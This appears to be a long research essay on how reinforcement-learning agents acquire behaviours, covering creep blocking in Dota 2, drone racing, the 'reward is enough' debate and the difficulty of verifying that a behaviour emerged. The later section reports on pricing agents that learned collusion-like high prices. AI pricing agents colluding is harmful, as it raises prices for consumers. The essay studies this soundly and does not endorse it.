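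Bansal and colleagues also trained agents whose movement reward never faded. In Sumo, these agents learned to stand and move towards the centre, but wrestlers trained in the usual way beat them comfortably. The sizes of the rewards help to explain this, since standing earns 5 points per step and 200 steps bring as much as a win, before discounting and other penalties. The researchers found that agents could not get started without the movement reward, though keeping it throughout training held the wrestlers back.

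Learning through competition also required suitable opponents. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one side often got so far ahead early on that the other could not recover. In a comparison of humanoid wrestlers, those that always faced the latest version won on average 25% of their matches against the other groups, while those that faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Different random starting points also led to different tactics, so the reward for winning did not determine which tactics the agents found.

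Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag with rewards that changed during training. In each five-minute game, two teams of two tried to carry each other's flags back to their own bases. The researchers listed 13 events, including picking up a flag, capturing it and tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base. Each of 30 agents began with its own random weights for these events, positive for the good ones and negative for the bad ones. From time to time, an agent that was doing badly against another copied that agent's network and reward weights, and sometimes raised or lowered a weight by 20%. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to earn its own rewards, while the copying favoured reward weights that led to more wins.

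Early in training, the agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later they reduced it and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture. Defence of the home base, which was not one of the 13 events, became more common towards the end of training as that penalty grew. This is what one would expect of an indirectly rewarded behaviour, although other things were changing at the same time.

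The agents also learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, a familiar tactic among human players. They were rewarded for picking up the flag but not for waiting. To track such behaviours, the researchers divided recorded games into two-second segments, used a program to sort these into 32 kinds of behaviour and counted each kind during training. Following a teammate became very common about halfway through training and then mostly disappeared, so examining the agents only at the end would have missed it.

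In capture the flag, an agent that played against itself and was rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that this reward was too sparse, but the discount factor may have been part of the problem. They set it to 0.99 with 15 decisions per second, so a reward's weight halved with every 4.6 seconds of delay. At the start of a five-minute game, the result would count for less than one part in 10¹⁹ of its full value. When Berner and colleagues trained a Dota 2 agent on results alone, they lengthened its horizon to an hour. This failure is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not have learned capture the flag from a reward for winning.

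### Racing drones that block

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) tested how much agents can learn from competition when the reward is simpler than the 13 events and the movement reward. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, they trained small drones in simulation to race in pairs through a series of gates, then flew them in a real hall.

A drone received 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for turning sharply. The formula rewards every gate passed, although the paper's introduction describes a reward only for finishing a lap before the opponent. The formula still has no term for flying fast, overtaking or getting in an opponent's way.

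The researchers compared four kinds of training, with drones trained alone or in pairs, using either this reward or a denser one for getting closer to the next gate. For pairs, the denser reward also included a term for overtaking. On tracks with obstacles, drones trained alone with the denser reward never completed a run. To get around an obstacle, they first had to fly away from the gate, which reduced their reward. Drones trained in pairs with the simpler reward won an average of 91% of their simulated races against the other three kinds.

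This comparison separates the effects of the reward and the opponent quite well, though not completely. Changing the reward without adding an opponent helped on one track with obstacles, where drones trained alone then completed 98% of their runs, but they completed none on the other. A drone flying alone is presumably always in the lead, so it would get 10 points for every gate, whereas a drone in a race can lose half of that by falling behind. Adding an opponent therefore also changes the incentive to fly fast.

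The trained drone flew at an average of 5.9 metres per second against a working opponent and 5.3 against one that had crashed. Once the opponent is out of the race, the larger reward for each gate is guaranteed, and extra speed only adds risk. The experiment is strong evidence that competition improved racing, but only suggestive evidence that the drones learned to block. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent into the gate's frame. Pasumarti and colleagues contrast this with the safer line that a drone took past a crashed opponent, but they do not report how often the drones blocked or whether blocking won them races.

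### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that what happened in such games might hold for intelligence in general, and that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their examples include a squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible and a kitchen robot that tries to keep a kitchen clean. The squirrel is rewarded only for food, but to get food it has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it has stored them and deal with other squirrels.

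The argument depends on the environment more than the title suggests. As quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), it holds that the natural world is so complex that success in it requires sophisticated abilities, so any behaviour that maximises reward must show them. Silver and colleagues also claim that agents could learn most or all of these abilities by trial and error. The two claims need different evidence, because a perfect hide-and-seek player would use ramps whether or not any training method could produce one.

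Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis was so vague that it was almost meaningless. He argued that its proponents offered no specific evidence and only pointed out that known solutions were consistent with maximising reward. This is a serious difficulty because a supporter can credit the reward if an agent builds a shelter, and blame the environment or the amount of training if it does not. The claim can be tested only if someone fixes the reward, the environment and the training in advance.

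Other critics doubt that a single number can express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining several objectives into one weighted total, which Silver and colleagues consider general enough. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on the current situation and action can express certain tasks. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and has to turn left in one and right in the other, in either order. Its position is all that the reward can take into account, and its turns do not affect where it goes next. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and b_L and b_R those in the second. Both correct routes should score more than both wrong ones, but

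(a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L) = (a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R)

The left side adds up the rewards for the correct routes, and the right side adds up the rewards for the wrong ones. The totals are equal, so the correct routes cannot both earn more than the wrong ones. The designer can solve this by making the reward also depend on the robot's first turn, but then has to know that the first turn matters.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the older idea that all goals amount to maximising a total reward. It argues that anyone who accepts this idea must also accept that any two outcomes can be compared and traded off on a common scale. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) questions whether this holds for animals, which have several needs at once, each with its own required level. For example, extra food does not make up for a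 lack of water. The paper accepts that a formula can combine several needs, but argues that the difficulty arises when needs act as minimum requirements.

Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence. Most of these objections apply only weakly to the games, however, because their designers could specify who had won. The games test the hypothesis's claim about learning and partly support it. In hide-and-seek, agents rewarded according to what the seekers could see learned to build, climb and barricade. But these few related skills transferred poorly and fell far short of the full range of abilities that Silver and colleagues have in mind. They also depended heavily on the environment and on large batches.

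The hide-and-seek reward was also unusually easy to learn from. Although simple, it was not sparse, because agents gained or lost a point at every step after the preparation phase. Even agents moving at random got feedback in their first game. The wrestlers lacked this early feedback, so they needed the movement reward at first.

### When the first reward never comes

If every game returns zero, every advantage is zero and training does not favour any action. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge can stay in this position for a long time. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare or misleading rewards.

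Competition does not necessarily solve the problem, because agents learn nothing from a win-or-lose reward until one side wins, and random players may never finish the game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, faced this in a strategy game where a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. The bases in a full game are at least 17 steps apart, and random agents rarely found the enemy's. So the researchers started with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart each time the agent won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent.

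With that help, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing became the best player in the world at the two-player game. It ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks in a row and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with a shaped reward led those trained with the win-or-lose reward by 150 rating points after 24 hours, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead was down to 90 points, or about 63%. The agents could learn without shaping, which mainly saved time here, but they still needed an easier start.

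A similar remedy has worked for language models. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on a graph-search problem that it never solved by chance. Denser rewards, incentives for varied answers and better credit assignment all failed to get the model learning. When they added easier problems of the same kind, the model eventually solved the hard ones with the same training algorithm.

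An agent can also fail when the final reward is reachable but an essential step towards it earns nothing. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) tested methods designed to identify essential steps and found that they could not do so when the steps were unrewarded. The methods did no better than general-purpose algorithms. What the agents learned depended heavily on how far the step was from the eventual reward. This fits the difference between a box that hides an agent almost immediately and a creep block that brings gold a minute later. In some tasks, adding rewards lowered the success rate, so the number of rewards alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is.

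Some agents explore purposefully before their first success. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gave a team of agents a description of a single goal state in a combat game instead of a reward for winning. After two million steps, they had never reached that state but had tried several distinct strategies. The researchers suspect that the agents learned from their failures how the environment worked and stopped repeating unsuccessful behaviour. An ordinary reward-based learner gets no such information when every reward is zero. The result suggests that even if maximising reward requires many abilities, an agent may need something besides the reward to find them.

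## Why is it hard to verify that an agent discovered a behaviour by itself?

It is easy to read three claims into OpenAI's brief account of creep blocking in Dota 2:

- The two-against-two model blocked its creeps.
- No term in its reward function paid for blocking directly.
- The model blocked for the sake of the effect, a fight nearer its own tower.

Each claim needs different evidence and has its own rival explanations. The public record rules out few of these explanations, but the rest can still be unlikely.

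### A forgotten reward or an inherited habit

OpenAI had written a "creep block" reward for its 2017 bot and was still using other code from that bot in 2018, including the random variations in its training games, so someone could have left the reward switched on. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out without seeing the run's settings, but it is unlikely. OpenAI specifically denied that the model had such a reward, and a developer surprised by the blocking would probably have checked that setting first. The bug that penalised heroes for reaching level 25 was easier to miss because it had no symptom as obvious as the blocking.

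Another reward term could have favoured blocking by accident. If the model had the penalty for straying from an assigned lane, for example, its heroes would have spent more time on the same path as their creeps. But a hero could avoid that penalty equally well by walking ahead of the creeps without blocking them, so the penalty would have made accidental blocks more common without rewarding them. The weights that Berner and colleagues published are for a later run, so they don't show whether this model had such a term, and even for that run, the list of changes omits small adjustments to the weights.

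The model could also have inherited the habit from an earlier one. OpenAI's developers had a method, which they called surgery, for moving what one network had learned into a larger or altered network. Suppose part of a network multiplies its inputs x by weights W. To add new inputs u, the developers gave them weights of zero:

W·x + 0·u = W·x

The altered network therefore chose the same actions as the old one at first, and further training could change the zeros. A hero that had learned to block for a reward would still block after surgery, even if the developers had since removed the reward. The habit might survive as long as blocking also brought more gold.

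Berner and colleagues describe surgery on OpenAI Five, whose main training run began after the two-against-two report, but the team had already tried surgery in 2017. Brockman told Y Combinator that several of them had stayed up all night during that year's tournament to do "surgery on our running experiment". Even so, the two-against-two model is unlikely to have inherited blocking from the 2017 bot. OpenAI wrote that blocking can be learned "from scratch", and the bot had a separate network for the opening block. A model that started from the bot's main network would probably have inherited its fighting but not its blocking.

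### Help from scripts and inputs

In June 2018, hand-written rules determined which items OpenAI Five bought and which abilities it improved, and they controlled the courier, a unit that carries items to heroes. None of these rules moved a hero in front of its creeps.

Shortly before the match with Arteezy, the team had one version of the 2017 bot play the first wave and a newer version play the rest. Brockman said they already had code for something similar. If a switch of this kind had remained in the two-against-two system, the old blocking network could have been playing the opening. This is one of the least likely explanations, because the team would have had to forget about the switch and then fail to recognise its own blocking network.

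It is much more likely that the model had inputs that made blocking easier to learn. A diagram of the five-hero network from OpenAI (2018) shows that the network received the time until the next wave and a grid of each hero's surroundings showing where creeps were. Both are useful for blocking, but human players can get much the same information from the screen, and knowing where the creeps are gives a hero no reason to slow them down. Such inputs would have given the model some help, but they would not contradict the claim about reward.

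OpenAI's developers gave this kind of help freely. In 2017, OpenAI described its approach as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". According to Brockman, one team member spent a lot of time watching the bot for odd decisions and working out how a different representation of the game might correct them. OpenAI did not say whether its phrase "special guidance" covered work like this.

OpenAI's general description of the inputs may also have been slightly inaccurate. In June 2018 it wrote that its agents had access to the same information as human players, but Berner and colleagues record that in August, seven weeks into the main run, they removed some "cheating" observations. They don't explain what these were.

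### Blocking or just walking?

A hero can delay its creeps by accident just by walking down the lane. To rule this out, OpenAI could have compared the length of such delays with the length of those the model caused, but it published no such comparison. Its developers had worked on blocking before, so they probably did not mistake accidental delays for blocking.

It is harder to judge by eye how reliably a model does something. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examined 30 training runs in small grid worlds and recorded whether each agent had acquired a task. Retesting the same saved agents on different random games changed the verdict for 8 of the 30. Similarly, a developer who watched a handful of Dota 2 games might see several good blocks from a model that usually blocked badly. So even the claim that the behaviour occurred needs a definition of a block and a count over many games.

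### One run out of how many?

Training depends on chance, from the random starting parameters to the actions the agent happens to try. The model could have drifted into blocking even if its reward did not favour it, but this is unlikely for a skill that requires continual, well-timed corrections. More plausibly, the model made a few good blocks by luck and its reward then strengthened the behaviour. That would still be a discovery, but another training run might not lead to it.

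One success gives very little information about how often this would happen. If only one run in 20 produced blocking, a single run would still have a 5% chance of showing it. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success is therefore compatible with any success rate from 5% to 100%. Four successes in four runs would raise the lower limit to about 47%, because 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05.

Researchers have measured how much chance can affect results by changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings except for the seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that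 every paper reviewed in the 2017 study used five seeds or fewer, as did the study itself.

More runs help, but researchers often need far more than their computing resources allow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games. They concluded that reliable comparisons of median scores on these games required 50 to 100 runs, although most published results came from three or five.

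An average can also hide runs that fail completely. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. One was Proximal Policy Optimization, which OpenAI used for Dota 2. When the task was to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of that algorithm's runs failed, and the usual range of one standard deviation around the average did not include those failures. A researcher who did only four runs would have a 24% chance of seeing no failure. Similarly, an agent could learn a tactic such as blocking well in some runs and never find it in others.

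A few runs can also give similar results by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, three runs on two of the tasks gave such similar results that the estimate looked precise, but the next 17 runs contradicted it.

Measuring one model carefully does not show what its reward usually produces. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards, with three runs each, and measured how far the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. Every run showed a statistically significant effect, but under one reward the effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third. A precise count of the Dota 2 model's blocks would likewise have described only that model.

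OpenAI's evidence on variation comes from the four five-against-five runs whose ratings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points. These were early runs at an eighth of the scale of the later repeat of OpenAI Five, and four results give only a rough estimate. If ratings follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.5 points. In another experiment, Berner and colleagues found that a run with a pool of only five heroes did unusually badly for its first 4,000 versions. They suspected instability in that run but did not investigate it in detail.

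A standard formula shows what such variation means for testing whether blocking improves play:

runs needed for each version ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation between runs and Δ (delta) is the difference to be detected. The factor 15.7 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting an improvement of 5 points then takes 16 runs for each version, and detecting one of 2 points takes about 99. If the standard deviation is 2 TrueSkill points, as OpenAI estimates, detecting a one-point benefit from blocking would take 63 runs each with and without blocking.

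Selective reporting makes a single success harder still to interpret. Suppose that blocking appears in 2% of runs and a team trains 50 models. The chance that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The team would probably notice that model and not mention the other 49. It would also notice other striking tactics, which increases the chance of finding something to report. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers can make this mistake unknowingly when they choose which seeds to report, and *How Many Random Seeds?* notes that some papers average only their best runs.

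OpenAI put creep blocking in a list of surprising findings, which it almost certainly selected from a larger set of results. One genuine case is still enough to show that a model can learn to block, but we can't tell from this example how often models fail to learn it.

### The cost of a repeat

The obvious check is to train the model again, but large projects can rarely do this. In June 2018, OpenAI was using 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores to train OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 180 years of games a day. Training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation by the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.

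Berner and colleagues repeated the training only once, in a run they called Rerun. It took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and they stopped when the new agent was winning over 98% of its games against the original. Measuring a one-point benefit with 126 runs of that size would have taken nearly 25 times as much computation as the original project. The two-against-two model presumably needed much less computation, but OpenAI did not report how much.

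Rerun also differed from the original run, which had gone through more than 20 rounds of surgery in ten months as the developers added heroes, items and inputs and as the game itself changed. The developers also experimented with the settings during training, and made frantic changes to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, in the last days before a tournament in August 2018. Rerun used the final version of the game and network from the start, with a much simpler schedule.

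The item Divine Rapier harmed the agents in Rerun but not in the original run. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original agents avoided this problem because the item was introduced only after the heroes were sharing all their rewards. If so, two runs can end with the same rules and inputs but learn differently because the developers introduced them in a different order, and a description of the final system is not enough to explain where a behaviour came from.

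The two-against-two run may have been simpler in this respect, since a team member left it training while he was away. But repeating it exactly would require the code, the settings and the version of the game from 2018, and OpenAI's post did not include the code or the trained parameters. Even the original random seed might not be enough, since Agarwal and colleagues note that graphics processors and machine-learning software can introduce randomness that a seed does not control. In OpenAI Five's training system, separate groups of machines played the games and updated the network without waiting for each other, so small differences in timing could also change the data the network learned from.

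### Spells cast out of sight

Indirect evidence can be strong when the designers did not know that a behaviour was useful. In August 2017, the professional player Sumail lost to OpenAI's one-against-one bot and pointed out that it had learned to cast damaging spells out of the opponent's sight. OpenAI traced the advantage to the magic wand, an item that stores charges when an enemy casts spells and lets its owner recover health. An opponent who cannot see the bot cast a spell gains no charge. OpenAI's developers had not known about this rule, so they could not have deliberately rewarded the bot for exploiting it.

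The developers' ignorance means that they did not reward the behaviour on purpose, but they could have rewarded it by accident, just as they accidentally penalised reaching level 25. For example, a reward for staying hidden, written for some other purpose, would have directly rewarded casting from out of sight. This is unlikely, because none of the rewards that OpenAI mentioned was for hiding, but its list was incomplete.

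The argument also assumes that the bot cast its spells this way because of the wand. An opponent that cannot see a hero finds it harder to strike back, so the bot may have been protecting its health instead. If so, the OpenAI developers' ignorance of the wand rule would prove nothing about the reward, because they certainly knew that being unseen could be an advantage.

The timing gives some support to the wand explanation. On the Monday of that week, the bot lost to the professional Pajkatt, who bought a wand early, a strategy the bot had never faced in training. The developers then added early wands to the training games, and Sumail noticed the hidden spells on Thursday. By making wands more common, the developers may have unknowingly increased the benefit of casting out of sight. They still had Monday's bot and could have checked whether it already cast spells this way, but they did not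 report such a comparison.

The same argument cannot support the creep-blocking story, because OpenAI knew about blocking and had already written a reward for it. The only evidence for the blocking is also the developers' own account, whereas an opponent who did not work for OpenAI noticed the hidden spells. OpenAI did not publish evidence in either case that the agent acted in order to produce the effect.

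### What an agent's predictions can show

Berner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's intentions are often difficult to infer. A hero attacking a tower may plan to destroy it, or may only be doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To investigate, they trained small additional networks, called prediction heads, to predict later events from OpenAI Five's internal state, which includes the memory that the main network carries from one step to the next.

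*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes the method of predicting future game events from trained agents. For an event such as the destruction of a tower, the target prediction is 1 just before it happens and slightly lower at each earlier step. The target is about 0.61 a minute before the event, and 0 if the event never happens. In 1,000 games of self-play, predictions based on more fully trained agents were generally better and could identify events earlier. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

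Some examples look like plans. In the second game against the world champions, the predictions showed the team attacking a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the heroes had approached it, and the predictions also included another tower in the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend that tower, the predicted attack disappeared. An agent that changed its plan would produce this pattern, but so would an accurate forecast that accounted for the new defender.

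The method can also predict when the enemy will destroy one of the team's own buildings, and when a hero is likely to die. In one case it predicted a hero's death, but the hero narrowly escaped. The agent presumably did not intend these events, so an accurate prediction shows that the internal state contains information about an event, not that the agent is trying to bring it about. Some of that information may just be where the heroes are and which way they are moving. Raiman and colleagues compared agents from different stages of training, but did not report how well they could predict the same events from the visible state of the game alone.

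Berner and colleagues also did not alter the internal state to see whether the heroes then behaved differently. The predictions had little influence on play. During training, the researchers prevented most of them from affecting the main network, although they let the prediction of winning have a very small effect. The prediction of each hero's final wealth also helped determine which hero bought shared items, but only through a hand-written rule.

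An agent's failures can reveal more about what it has learned than its successes. OpenAI reported in 2018 that its agents had learned to walk out of areas where projectiles were falling, but not to avoid entering them. At the time, the agents had no input showing where these areas were, but they could see their health falling. This strongly suggests that they were responding to the damage rather than recognising the danger in advance.

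OpenAI has published no comparable observation about creep blocking, and neither study of the predictions examined it. A prediction head might have shown that a blocking hero's internal state indicated where the creeps would meet. But a hero that delayed its creeps by accident might have the same information, so this would not show that the hero blocked them in order to move the fight.

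## Which experiments can show where a behaviour came from?

To find out why training produced a behaviour, researchers have to change the reward, the game or the agent's actions and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### What researchers can change

The most obvious experiment is an ablation, in which researchers remove one reward term and train again. If heroes stop blocking creeps once the reward for blocking is gone, they probably needed that reward. If they still block, the remaining terms were enough, though the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing a term can also change what else the agent learns. Without a reward for gold, a hero might not block because blocking no longer increases its reward, or because it never learned to fight well enough to benefit from a better position.

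Researchers can instead remove the link between blocking and its reward, as in the toy version of the game. In a real game, this test is fair only if the change removes that one consequence and nothing else.

Repeated runs from fresh random parameters show how often the behaviour appears and rule out the possibility that it was carried over from earlier training. They can't rule out a forgotten reward for blocking, because that reward would still be in the code and would produce blocking in run after run.

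Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different stages of training, can show when a behaviour began. If heroes blocked well before they could land last hits, they cannot have learned to block because it brought them extra last hits. If they could land last hits first, that is much weaker evidence that last hits led to blocking, because agents get better at many things at once.

Finally, researchers can briefly force a trained agent to depart from its usual behaviour and watch how it and the other agents respond. This shows what they do in situations they normally avoid. But agents have little experience of such situations, so their responses may be accidents that training never corrected. Economists have argued about this problem since 2020.

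### Pricing agents that seemed to punish each other

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two learning agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent's only reward was its own firm's profit. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Both firms had a cost of 1 per unit. If each firm simply chose its best price for the current period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.93. The agents chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and remembered only the two prices from the period before, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each agent kept a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation, 3,375 numbers in all. After each period it updated one of them:

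new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

This method is called Q-learning. In the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor γ was 0.95. The agents chose all their prices at random at first, but only 67% of them after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. A session ended when neither agent had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. Each session took only seconds of computing time, so Calvano and colleagues could run 1,000.

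The agents ended up charging high prices, and their average profit was 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. But economists call high prices collusion only if punishment sustains them by making it unprofitable for a firm to undercut its rival. Firms may also charge high prices because they have not noticed that a lower price would earn more.

Two of the controls remove the link between undercutting and punishment. Agents with no memory cannot respond to a rival's last price, and agents that give little weight to future profits have little reason to avoid a response. Agents without memory earned only slightly more than the coarse set of prices would explain. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the profit gain from 85% to 16%, but lowering it further raised the gain slightly, contrary to theory. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because the discount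 factor also affects how fast the agents learn, so the control may not have isolated the effect of punishment.

They then took agents that had finished learning and forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period. They chose the cut that would earn the most in that period, then let the agent return to its own strategy. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall, typically 3–4% of discounted profit.

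When the forced cut was small, both agents then cut their prices further. Calvano and colleagues argued that the further cuts made sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just returning to a stable level.

The researchers also measured profits throughout training. High profits at the start weren't evidence of cooperation, because random prices are on average above the competitive level. The researchers therefore calculated what the agents would have earned by charging the competitive price whenever they weren't exploring. Actual profits rose above that baseline long before the agents had settled on a strategy, so cooperation began while they were still exploring.

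### A threat, or an opportunity never tried?

Critics suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents had not explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, trained agents to operate batteries and showed that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that this can happen and called it spurious collusion. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. In one version, agents tried random prices, as in 2020. In the other, every profit estimate started far too high, so an agent tried a price, lowered its estimate and moved on to another until its estimates matched its actual profits. Under random exploration, agents without memory, which cannot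 punish rivals, almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With the inflated estimates, they settled at much higher prices.

Agents with memory gave similar results. Under random exploration, prices were high only when the agents cared enough about the future, and they punished forced price cuts. With inflated estimates, prices were high even when the agents barely cared about the future. The 2020 agents explored at random and priced competitively when punishment was impossible, which is good evidence that poor exploration doesn't explain all high prices. It is less clear that punishment kept the other agents' prices high.

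Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, made an agent raise its price instead of cutting it and found that price rises also set off price wars. Calvano and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this finding in their 2023 note. They pointed out that a textbook punishment strategy can punish any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, but admitted that it was puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error.

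Both explanations are mathematically possible. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that Q-learning firms can get stuck at a high price because they never find out that undercutting pays, and that they can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. They also gave conditions under which the firms' tables contain a real threat. Their lower bound on the probability of getting stuck counts only one path, on which every firm happens to choose the high price throughout exploration, so it shows that firms can get stuck but not how often they do.

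Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 2020 market, switched learning off and repeated the forced price cut. The same pattern appeared, with the rival cutting its price in 1,013 pairs and prices returning to their old course in 1,006. They then ran further tests on the same agents.

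| Test | What one would expect if agents had learned to deter undercutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | Perhaps a milder response than to a cut | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Each agent still makes its threat, so prices stay high | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels |
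| Play against a program that charges a high price until undercut, then competes forever | The agent keeps its price high | 77% of agents undercut the program within four periods |
| Calculate the most profitable response to the partner's strategy | The agent gains nothing by switching to it | Switching raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average |

Once learning is off, the last two prices completely determine the next two, so play must eventually settle at one pair of prices or repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, only one such price pair or cycle existed, so prices were bound to return to it after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers brought prices back in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained agents, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5. A return to high prices is therefore weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

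This explains the return better than it explains the price war. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell from about 1.78 to 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. The average of the 15 available prices is 1.70, so a jump to a random price would usually have ended higher. Training seems to have taught the agents to respond to disturbances with low prices, whatever the reason.

The table of estimates was also large enough to represent a punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same format, and both worked as intended. The trained agents could have used such a strategy but did not.

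The best-response calculation matters most for the dispute. The forced one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in 2020. But a firm that wanted to exploit its partner would plan for the partner's reaction rather than undercut once and return to its old strategy, and that plan was usually profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report a related finding in *Collusion by mistake*, where more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones in simulations.

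The 17.5% may overstate the opportunity that the original agents missed. The 2026 agents trained for a fixed two million periods, with a restart every 10,000, rather than until their strategies were stable. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the 2020 rules, the average gain was still 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise figure.

Researchers also disagree about whether these results matter in real markets. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive strategies to be useful to a firm, and that competitors would all have to start using the same algorithm with the same settings at the same time. Frick (2026) partly answers the objection about speed in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. The agents in that study used a newer method that learns about neighbouring prices together, and could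 reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of simulations, punishment made one-period deviations unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this kind of test too weak for Q-learning, so a longer deviation might still be profitable.

Agents rewarded only for profit reliably learned to charge high prices together. Researchers still disagree about whether the agents learned to threaten each other or only failed to find a better strategy. Experiments on creep blocking therefore need controls for any response that looks purposeful, including a push in the opposite direction and a comparison with untrained agents.

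### Messages that nobody used

A behaviour can look purposeful even when it has no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained two agents to play a simple game. Both agents saw a table of the rewards each would receive for every combination of actions. Each agent sent the other one message, and then both acted at the same time. There was no penalty for sending a message and no reward for sending or using one.

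When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs each round, which made the other agent's choice harder to predict. Now the agents' messages said something about what they were about to do. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

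speaker consistency = sum over all a and m of p(a, m) × ln[ p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) × p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together. If actions and messages are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. With two equally common actions and two messages, a message that always revealed the action would score ln 2, or 0.69. One that was right 80% of the time would score 0.19, close to the 0.20 that the agents reached in the smallest game.

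Lowe and colleagues call such informative messages positive signalling. Communication also requires positive listening, which means that a message changes what the other agent does. They measured this "causal influence of communication" by changing the message, keeping the payoffs the same, and calculating how much the listener's choice of action changed. The influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The agents were announcing their actions, but their partners almost always ignored the messages.

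Further experiments showed where the signals came from.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
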